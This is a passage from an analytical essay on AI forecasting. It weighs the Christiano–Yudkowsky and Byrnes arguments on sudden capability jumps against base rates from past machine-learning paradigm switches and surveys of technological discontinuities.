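Yudkowsky's other main complaint was that people find the smooth trend only afterwards. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew when earlier machines hadn't. A historian can fit that flight into a long story about travel, but Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could have used that story beforehand to predict it.

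He also pointed out that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. In a nuclear reactor, the multiplication factor is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before. After 10,000 generations, one neutron leads to an average of 0.00005 neutrons if the factor is 0.999, and about 22,000 if it is 1.001. Raising the factor by 0.2% therefore makes the final number of neutrons nearly 500 million times larger.

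None of the machine learning episodes follows this pattern, though Yudkowsky's milder example is fair. He argued that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in Go. Results can therefore jump even when methods improve gradually.

Christiano predicted how he and Yudkowsky would argue about AlphaGo Zero. He would say that it wasn't far above the trend for Go programs based on deep learning, if one extrapolated that trend backwards. Yudkowsky would say that the trend didn't count because nobody had been measuring it. Christiano would reply that nobody had measured it because such programs had been worse than traditional ones until about two years earlier, and the prize was too small to attract a huge effort.

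In his general account, new technologies start out worse than the old ones and improve until they overtake them. In a small field, nobody pays attention before that point, but in a large field, people notice and invest early. He acknowledged that a private project could still seem to appear suddenly, for example after 20 person-years of unpublished work.

AlexNet partly supports both sides. Convolutional networks were already setting records on smaller benchmarks, so there was an early curve of progress like the one Christiano describes, but those results didn't show how large the jump on ImageNet would be. The transformer's first translation scores likewise didn't show how important it would become.

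Yudkowsky had allowed for a history like the transformer's. He said that a big idea might work only slightly better when first demonstrated and be 4 or 10 times as efficient a couple of years later, after other people had refined it. He thought this would matter a great deal to Christiano and very little to him. A gain that grows with scale produces the same pattern even without refinements, which may be part of why the two disagreed about whether the transformer was a large advance.

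### Language models without the transformer

Christiano had first set the transformer aside because he thought its measured effect wasn't that big. He added that he would be surprised if an idea turned a method that didn't scale into one that did. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the transformer was such an idea. Hardly anyone had trained an LSTM with more than 100 million weights, because larger ones improved too slowly to be worthwhile. Gwern wrote that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent ten million dollars on a giant recurrent network, seen poor results and stopped. Gwern thought we could observe this "by simply looking", since no better recurrent network had appeared to keep progress on trend.

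Christiano disagreed that anyone could observe what would have happened without the transformer, because that depends on what other researchers would have tried, and once the transformer was available they had much less reason to improve the LSTM. He also asked which alternative history Gwern had in mind. Researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs before 2017, so the missing idea might be attention itself or only the step of using it alone. Christiano thought the transformer came about mostly by removing the LSTM from a system that already had attention.

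Later work suggests that without the transformer, progress in language modelling would have slowed rather than stopped. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM's loss kept falling as compute rose, but more slowly than the transformer's. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, a 2025 essay on sudden progress in AI, lists several newer architectures that match the transformer without substantially beating it, including two recurrent ones, RWKV and xLSTM. Researchers could therefore eventually make recurrent networks competitive, but they had years of work on transformers to draw on. Gwern had already made that point about another revived design, which researchers reached by removing parts from a modern transformer until little was left. The delay might have been several years, but there is no good way to estimate how many.

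Gwern and Christiano also disagreed about unused hardware. Gwern argued that the longer researchers went without the transformer, the more computing power would have accumulated for it to use. Christiano accepted the logic and gave a case in which such a buildup would cause a sudden leap. Suppose the existing method stops improving at 10^25 operations, but researchers are already using 10^30. They are wasting nearly all of that compute, and a method that could use it might advance enormously in its first large run.

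He thought the transformer was a poor example, because LSTMs were reaching their limit at about the scale researchers then used. There was no large stock of idle compute for the transformer to use, and developers had to raise their spending each year to get its later gains. He also expected rapid spending increases to become harder. A hundredfold increase is easy when that means spending $1 million, but when it means $10 billion, he expected it only for the most important tasks.

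### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on because each thought his own view fit ordinary trends, so they often made the same short-term predictions. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was one of the few questions on which they gave different probabilities.

Yudkowsky chose it because a machine proof would be a great intellectual feat with little direct effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of an automated proof before the world economy grew by a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave 40% if very powerful AI arrived within about five years and 65% if it took longer. (His figures were for a proof before AI ended the world, which he expected to happen without an economic boom first.)

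The proof came on November 20, 2026, while world growth was still far below 7%. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof while working with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs.

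Yudkowsky did slightly better here. His side gave the event a probability of 40% to 65% and the other side gave 33%, so the result favours him by a factor of 1.2 to 2. Christiano had also said the next day that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much. The proof came from one of the best-funded AI companies, and it would have been stronger evidence for Yudkowsky if it had come from a small unknown team. It also followed a run of other results, including OpenAI's solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

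### Byrnes's case for an abrupt switch

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, makes the most detailed recent case that the next switch will be unlike the earlier ones. He thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects a different, more brain-like learning method to reach it, probably in 5 to 25 years.

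His evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex. He describes it as a fairly uniform learning system that starts out random, with a design simple enough to fit in a small genome. Humans learned farming, science and rocketry without any change to that design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so at least one very powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

He expects this method to need about a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, so this would be about 2 × 10^22. He also expects that getting from the first clearly relevant version to superintelligence will require very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. That would take at most about two years.

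The last estimate depends on an analogy with AlphaZero. A language model gets most of its ability by imitating people, so it becomes useful early and then, in Byrnes's view, meets a ceiling at what people already know. AlphaZero started from random play, without human games to imitate. By the time it played as well as a skilled person, it had solved nearly all the hard problems, and a little more training took it far beyond that level. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to stay unimpressive for a long time and then pass through the human range just as quickly. Silver and Sutton argue only that experience can take AI past human knowledge, while Byrnes adds that a method of this kind would do so quickly.

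Progress in Go partly supports Byrnes. A commenter on his essay notes that AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run. The research was also quick, as DeepMind took two years to get from AlphaGo's first professional-level version to AlphaGo Zero. With 15 to 20 people, that is 30 to 40 person-years, close to the top of Byrnes's range.

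The same commenter nevertheless expects a slower transition. By hour 40 the run had used 2.7 times as much compute as by hour 15, and performance had risen by about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability, or more than 4 for each tenfold increase in compute. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, because developers change the training settings partway through and the network may be the wrong size for a short run. Allowing for this, the commenter estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from skilled amateur to strongly superhuman would take 30 to 300 times the compute.

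The commenter expects future AI at the level of top experts to improve by only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times the compute. A developer with a thousandfold reserve of compute could achieve most, but not all, of that gain at once.

The commenter also objects that developers would mix the new method with imitation. An early version too weak to learn everything from scratch could start from human examples or work alongside a language model, and would be useful sooner and at a lower level of capability. DeepMind's Go programs started from human games and made most of their gains before DeepMind stopped using those games.

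Christiano had described the evidence that would change his mind in almost the same terms. He did not count AlphaGo as a surprise, because it added neural networks to existing Go programs in a fairly obvious way. He would have been surprised if AlphaZero had worked when AlphaGo hadn't, and the result had been important. Byrnes is in effect predicting such a case, a method that can't borrow from human examples and so has no useful intermediate versions. Neither language models nor any of the five switches since 2012 fit that description. Byrnes's case therefore rests on his beliefs about the brain, and the precedents lend it little support.

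Byrnes agrees that sudden breakthroughs in potentially very profitable technologies are rare, and lists a few, including Bitcoin, wheels on suitcases and perhaps nuclear chain reactions. He also used the Riemann hypothesis, then still open, to argue that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time despite large rewards for finding it. The first proof, at 17 million lines, doesn't look like a simple idea that everyone had missed, although someone may yet find a shorter proof. Byrnes had also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software, but Claude's part in the proof makes that harder to believe.

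### A sum of small steps

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, defended the opposite view in an online discussion in 2025. He cited a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Participants had cut the training time 15-fold using 21 separate innovations, which affected almost every part of the model and its software. If the innovations had contributed equally, each would have made training only about 14% faster. With that many sources of improvement, progress stays smooth even though each step is a distinct invention.

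Thane Ruthenis, on the other side, pointed out that the best technology for a task often comes from a different line of research than the technology it replaces, as the car did not come from improving the horse. Kwa agreed but thought that performance could still be continuous, since cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses and early refrigerators leaked ammonia into the ice. Ruthenis suggested that this happens because people start using a new technology as soon as it is slightly better than the old one.

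Kwa also judged that the move from LSTMs to transformers had less than doubled the rate of progress in language modelling. He estimated that the rate would have to rise about eightfold for one idea in the 2030s to lead to an AI takeover within a year, after little progress before it. He gave a 50% chance that another big architectural idea would cause a real jump instead of only a faster trend.

Byrnes addressed the small-steps argument in a note he added to his essay in July 2026. He thinks the long tail of improvements comes from language models' reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like method wouldn't have one. Patel and Han's finding that better data explains most of the recent gains gives his view some support, but the record outside language models doesn't. DQN and AlphaGo Zero both learned from their own play, yet DQN needed six separate extensions to become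 Rainbow, and AlphaGo Zero gained hundreds of Elo points from changes to its network.

### What would make the next switch larger or smaller

Existing hardware could make such a jump larger. AlexNet ran on two consumer gaming cards, so it could exploit years of improvement in chips built for another purpose. The stock of hardware is now far larger. If Byrnes is right about how much compute a new method would need, the machines that trained GPT-4 could supply a thousand times that amount. Experiments at this scale are also getting cheaper. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that a training run with as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime cost about $200,000, and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Heavy investment leaves fewer good ideas untried, but it also pays for the data centres that would let someone scale up a neglected idea in weeks.

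When a method's gain appears only at scale, its effect depends on who tries the method first. The transformer was already a little better at the scale of 2017, so developers adopted it early and its advantage grew as they spent more. A method that was worse in every small test might go unused until someone tried it in a very large run, and then the whole gain would appear at once. A laboratory that tested self-play in Go for only a few hours, for example, would have rejected it.

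A switch that developers have already partly made should bring a smaller jump. Go is the clearest precedent, since removing human games from a program that already used self-play added less than a year of progress. With reasoning models, developers have partly made a similar switch in language modelling, and extending those models' training to more subjects would probably resemble the later steps in Go. This reason for expecting a small jump wouldn't apply to Byrnes's method, which would be a fresh start.

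Slow feedback from the real world would also hold a new method back. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, learning over 196 rounds of 25,000 games each. If the results of each round had taken a week to arrive, as they might in a medical or business trial, the same training would have taken nearly four years. Running more trials in parallel would make each round more informative but wouldn't shorten the wait. The precedents don't show how much this matters, because in all of them a computer could score an answer or a finished game almost immediately.

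## The base rate for a switch to experience-driven training

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree mostly about how the next switch will differ from the earlier ones. Before considering those differences, it helps to ask how often the earlier switches brought a jump. That frequency is a base rate, and we can then raise or lower it if there are reasons to think the next switch is special.

### The six episodes compared

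"Unknown" means that nobody seems to have published the necessary data. "Not measurable" means that there was too little earlier progress to compare with.

| Episode | What changed | Years of earlier progress | Compute-equivalent gain | Slope change | Prior trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (1991) | Self-play replaced expert games | Not measurable | Unknown | Unclear | Flat for 12 years, from estimated scores |
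| AlexNet (2012) | Learned features replaced hand-designed ones | 3 to 6 | Unknown | Yes | Very weak, two contests |
| Deep Q-networks (2013) | Learned features replaced hand-designed ones | Not measurable | Unknown | Not measurable | Almost none |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Self-play from random moves replaced a start from human games | 0.7 | Unknown | Unknown | Good, many years of Go programs |
| Transformer (2017) | Attention replaced recurrence | 0.1 in translation, 0.9 to 2 in language modelling | 5 to 6 in translation, 10 to 77 in language modelling | Weak evidence | Under a year in translation, about five in language modelling |
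| Reasoning models (2024) | Developers added reward for right answers to imitation | 1.25 | About 10 | Yes | Fair, about two years |

Deep Q-networks needed 4 to 20 times less experience than a rival program on two Atari games, which is the closest thing to a compute-equivalent gain for them. The 0.7-year figure for AlphaGo Zero covers only the last step, from AlphaGo Master, but the whole AlphaGo series ended about 11 years ahead of the old trend.

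Reward replaced at least some human examples in three of the six cases, TD-Gammon, AlphaGo Zero and the reasoning models. We have a compute-equivalent gain only for the reasoning models, so we have a single estimate of how much compute this kind of change saves.

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* sets aside AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master as outliers because most of their training compute went into simulated games. Including them lowers the estimated growth of the largest models' compute since 2018 from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. AlphaGo Zero, the clearest precedent for experience-driven training, therefore came with an unusual burst of compute, and a similar burst could cause part of any future jump in scores.

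### From compute to years

If developers multiply their training compute by g each year, a compute-equivalent gain of G is worth

years = ln(G) ÷ ln(g)

Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6). At that rate, a tenfold gain equals ln 10 ÷ ln 4.1 = 1.6 years of compute growth, and the transformer's estimated 77-fold gain equals ln 77 ÷ ln 4.1 = 3.1 years. Using either end of the interval changes these results by less than 10%.

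Researchers were also finding better algorithms and data, so developers using the old method would have caught up sooner than growth in compute alone would suggest. If these improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of s each year, the formula should use ln(g × s) instead of ln(g).

Estimates of s vary a lot. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three with halving times of 6 to 8 months, or about 3-fold to 4-fold a year. A newsletter article from Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The highest estimate, about 60-fold, is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how little compute later models need to match the ability of earlier ones.

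The table's last column gives the gain that would be worth ten years. The 5-fold rate is the growth in compute for the leading language models since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

| Yearly growth | A 10-fold gain | A 77-fold gain | Gain worth ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 4.1-fold | 1.6 years | 3.1 years | 1.3 × 10^6 |
| Compute 5-fold | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 9.8 × 10^6 |
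| Compute 4.1-fold, software 3-fold | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 7.9 × 10^10 |
| Compute 4.1-fold, software 10-fold | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.3 × 10^16 |

For reasoning models, the tenfold gain works out to 0.6 to 1.6 years. That range includes the 1.25 years calculated from benchmark scores, which is some evidence that the two methods measure the same thing.

The last two rows probably shorten the transformer's figure too much. Most estimates of software progress cover years in which developers were adopting the transformer, so they already include some of its gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that everything except the transformer and Chinchilla scaling added up to a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year. With other software progress at that pace, the transformer's 77-fold gain is worth 2.9 years. Their estimate leaves out better data, though, and including it would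 lower that figure.

Expressing a very large gain as an equivalent increase in compute doesn't mean much. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes that there isn't enough text to train an ordinary model with many orders of magnitude more compute than Grok 4 used. More compute alone therefore couldn't have produced the same improvement.

### Ten-year jumps and the rule of succession

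None of the six switches, taken on its own, has a measured jump of ten years or more. That doesn't make the chance zero. The rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century, is a standard way to estimate a chance from very few cases. If something happened k times in n cases, its estimated chance in the next case is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule assumes that before the first case, every chance of a jump from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. It then weights each value by how likely it makes the observed cases. If the true chance were 10%, six switches in a row would pass without a jump 53% of the time (0.9^6). At 30% this would happen 12% of the time, and at 50% less than 2% of the time. The weighted average of all the values is 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

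The count could arguably be one jump instead of none. The AlphaGo series as a whole made more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and so did AlexNet on a logarithmic scale if the trend is drawn from the 2010 winner to the 2012 runner-up.

| Cases | Ten-year jumps | Estimated chance | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0 | 12.5% | 0.7% to 35% |
| All six | 1 | 25% | 5% to 52% |
| The three that replaced human examples | 0 | 20% | 1% to 53% |
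| The three that replaced human examples | 1 | 40% | 10% to 75% |

The ranges are very wide. With three cases and no jumps, the true chance of a jump could be 1% or just over 50%.

The estimate is higher for the three closest precedents than for all six because there are fewer of them. The rule gives 50% with no cases, and each case without a jump lowers the estimate. The difference is not evidence that replacing human examples makes a jump more likely.

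The 40% is the hardest of these numbers to defend because it depends on attributing the AlphaGo series' entire 11-year lead to the removal of human games. Programs that started from human games had already gained about 10 of those years.

The count of no jumps in six cases includes TD-Gammon and deep Q-networks, although nobody can measure whether either produced a jump. Leaving them out gives no jumps in four cases and an estimate of 17%. If we also exclude precedents that didn't replace human examples, only AlphaGo Zero and the reasoning models remain, and the estimate is 25%.

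### Counting slope changes

Progress sped up after AlexNet and after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the recent acceleration at 90% on the Epoch Capabilities Index but 40% on METR's time horizon.

Two of the six cases show a slope change, which gives an estimate of 37.5%, with a 90% range of 13% to 66%. This again counts unmeasured cases as failures. TD-Gammon, deep Q-networks and AlphaGo Zero provide no usable evidence about the later rate of progress. Excluding them leaves two slope changes in three cases and raises the estimate to 60%, with a 90% range of 25% to 90%. Counting the transformer's scale-dependent gain as a slope change raises the two estimates to 50% and 80%.

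Of the three cases that replaced human examples, only the reasoning models clearly qualify, which gives an estimate of 40%. Counting TD-Gammon's rapid improvement after a flat decade raises the estimate to 60%, but one team made all of that progress with one program.

So a lasting speed-up looks at least twice as likely as a ten-year jump. A speed-up can also add up to a ten-year lead over time. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, reasoning models gain 14 points a year and other models gain 6, so the lead over the old trend grows by 8 ÷ 6 = 1.3 years every year. If both trends continued, the lead would grow from the first jump of 1.25 years to ten years by mid-2031, about six and a half years after o1.

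### The AI Impacts survey

There are many more cases in technologies outside AI. AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found ten events that clearly put some metric more than a century ahead of its trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and nuclear weapons in 1945. Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower, clearly put a metric 10 to 100 years ahead. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of trend, but the earlier data were so uneven that these jumps may not have been surprising.

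The rate depends on what one divides by. For clear jumps of more than a century, AI Impacts' figures give:

| Unit | Chance of a jump |
|---|---|
| One trend, over its whole recorded history | 32% |
| One new data point in a trend | 1.4% |
| One trend in one year | 0.1% |

A paradigm switch is a bigger event than a typical data point, but a technology may go through several switches, so the chance of a jump per switch should be between 1.4% and 32%. The bar for the six episodes was a jump of only ten years, and 42% of trends have a clear jump of at least that size.

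The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern, completed in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following a curve that accelerates toward infinity. For the fastest trip around the world, Sempere found that Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was 1 year ahead of the trend in travel time and 27.5 years ahead of the trend in its logarithm. If AI progress is already accelerating, a straight line fitted to the past will make the next improvement look more like a jump than it is.

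The survey also supports counting slope changes. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. The discovery of a new ceramic in 1987 raised it by the equivalent of 140 years of progress at that rate, and afterward it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. This is a quick observation, not a careful test, but it suggests that jumps and slope changes often occur together.

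Only two of the trends concern AI, the ImageNet error rate and the ratings of chess programs. Neither contains a jump of ten years.

### How the survey's trends were selected

The researchers chose most of these trends because they looked likely to contain a jump. AI Impacts (2019) acknowledges that this probably skews the cases heavily toward large discontinuities.

If 50 out of 1,000 trends contain a jump, and people nominate 40% of those for a survey but only 4% of the rest, the survey will cover 20 trends with a jump and 38 without. Jumps will then appear in 34% of the surveyed trends, close to AI Impacts' 32%, even though the true rate is 5%. These nomination rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

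Sempere raised the same worry about the Great Eastern, which came to notice because it was surprising, and suggested going through general lists of engineering and science instead. *A prior for technological discontinuities* does this with 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't looking for jumps. By the essay's count, 19 of the 50 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. If a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard for a large and clear jump, the rate is 8%, which the essay rounds to about 10%.

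This avoids one bias but is less precise, since it rests on one person's quick judgement after reading mostly Wikipedia articles. The essay acknowledges that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. In a reply, a member of the AI Impacts project noted that the survey had covered eight of the same technologies and found large, clear jumps in three.

The same reply notes that some entries on the list are as broad as robotics and others as narrow as condoms. A broad field contains many separate technologies, so it will probably have at least one jump somewhere even if jumps are rare. AI is also a broad field, so the chance that some AI metric jumps is much higher than the chance that one particular switch brings a general jump.

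For AI, the essay raises the chance that the technology jumps at all to 30%, and puts the chance of a jump at about 2% a year if it does. Together these imply about a 5.5% chance over ten years. The essay calls this adjustment unprincipled, and adds that the odds may hold only while people do the research. The more sceptical *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, reports no convincing argument for expecting large jumps in AI more often than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, but leaves the question open. "Extremely low" fits the survey's rate of 0.1% a year much better than its rate of 32% per trend.

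These outside figures can replace the 50% that the rule of succession starts from. If p is the starting estimate and counts for as much as m cases, then after k jumps in n cases the new estimate is

(k + m × p) ÷ (n + m)

With p at 50% and m at 2, this is the rule of succession.

| Starting estimate | No jumps in six | One jump in six |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 24% | 6% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 15% |

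The lower starting points seem more sensible, because hardly anyone who has looked at the history of technology would start from even odds of a ten-year jump. But they don't match this case exactly. Both the 24% and the 10% describe a technology's whole history, so they should be too high for a single switch. The 10% also refers to jumps of over a century, which should make it too low for a ten-year threshold.

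### Famous successes and failed switches

The six episodes are also a biased sample, because people remember them for their success. Go programs adopted a new kind of tree search in 2006, and speech recognition moved to deep networks between about 2009 and 2012. Both switches changed a field's main method, but neither is as famous as AlexNet. A complete list of switches would probably contain a smaller share of dramatic ones.

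This bias toward famous cases makes the low count of ten-year jumps more convincing, since even most of the famous cases fall well short. But it makes the count of slope changes less convincing. AlexNet may be famous because image recognition improved so fast afterwards, and a similar switch with nothing remarkable after it would not have made the list.

These precedents include no failed attempts. The most relevant failures are NeuroGo and RLGO, early self-play Go programs that never got past a weak amateur level. In language modelling, researchers proposed many changes to the LSTM, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found little benefit from many of them.

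Adding NeuroGo, RLGO and the LSTM variants as three more cases without a jump lowers the estimate from 12.5% to 9%, or from 25% to 18% if one of the earlier cases counts as a jump. For the three cases that replaced human examples, adding only the two Go programs lowers the estimate from 20% to 14%, or from 40% to 29% if one of the three counts as a jump. There must be far more failures than these, because researchers rarely write up a method that didn't work.

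Whether to count failures depends on the question. If someone announces a promising new way to learn from experience and we want to know whether it will bring a jump, we should count them, and the chance is very low. If the leading developers have already adopted the method, it has passed a test that NeuroGo and RLGO failed, so only completed switches are comparable. Extending the training of reasoning models, which are already in use, fits this second case, while a method that nobody has yet made to work, such as the brain-like one Byrnes expects, fits the first.

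A method that has failed can still succeed later. Self-play in Go looked like a dead end for about two decades before AlphaGo Zero, and some of the other recorded failures may be methods that nobody has tried with enough compute.

### Six cases with shared causes

The rule of succession treats the cases as independent, and they clearly aren't. DeepMind built both AlphaGo Zero and the first deep Q-network, the deep Q-network used Krizhevsky's code, and reasoning models are transformers. All the episodes after TD-Gammon also depended on the same rapid improvement in chips. If something about the years from 2012 to 2024 kept jumps small, it could have affected five of the six cases.

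A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between them. With six cases and an invented correlation of 0.2, this gives

6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 3

The six cases would then carry as much information as three independent ones. With no jumps among them, the estimate would rise from 12.5% to 20% and the top of its range from 35% to 53%. It would rise because the record should move us less from our starting estimate, not because the correction shows that jumps are more common. The choice of starting estimate therefore matters even more.

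### Ten years in a faster field

A jump equal to ten years of progress is also much bigger today than in the 1980s. Backgammon programs were barely improving then, so a small gain could equal decades of progress. Compute alone now grows 4.1-fold a year, so to be ten years ahead, a new method would have to match what existing methods could do with 1.3 million times as much compute.

The requirement is equally extreme on other measures. Ten years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent rate of 14 points a year, would be 140 points, while GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5 are about 36 points apart. The time horizon METR measures has lately doubled every 3.6 months, so ten years at that rate would be 33 doublings, or a factor of about ten billion.

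Even a huge secret project might not meet the bar for a discontinuity. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities* imagined a government programme that, after five years in secret, suddenly revealed a trillion-dollar AI system when the largest existing projects cost about $100 million. The commenter equated this 10,000-fold leap in spending to slightly under four years of progress, because the compute used for the largest training runs had been growing so quickly. If that compute grew 4.1-fold a year, the leap would equal about 6.5 years of progress.

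The ten-year bar therefore nearly guarantees a low count for recent switches, so it makes sense to repeat the count with a one-year bar. AlexNet passes, and reasoning models pass on the capabilities index, though they were only about a month ahead on METR's time horizon. AlphaGo Zero falls short at 0.7 years. The transformer is borderline because it fails in translation but probably passes in language modelling. Without the transformer, two of the four measured cases pass, which gives an estimate of 50% with a 90% range of 19% to 81%. Including the transformer raises the estimate to 67%.

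A one-year threshold will also get harder to meet. At the faster rate of progress since 2024, o1's lead of 1.25 years would amount to only about half a year of progress.

The size of a gain in compute doesn't change in this way, so it is a better basis for a forecast. The central estimates for reasoning models and for the transformer as a language model are both around tenfold, apart from the 77-fold extrapolation. If compute grows 5-fold and software improves 3-fold each year, another tenfold gain would put a developer about ten months ahead.
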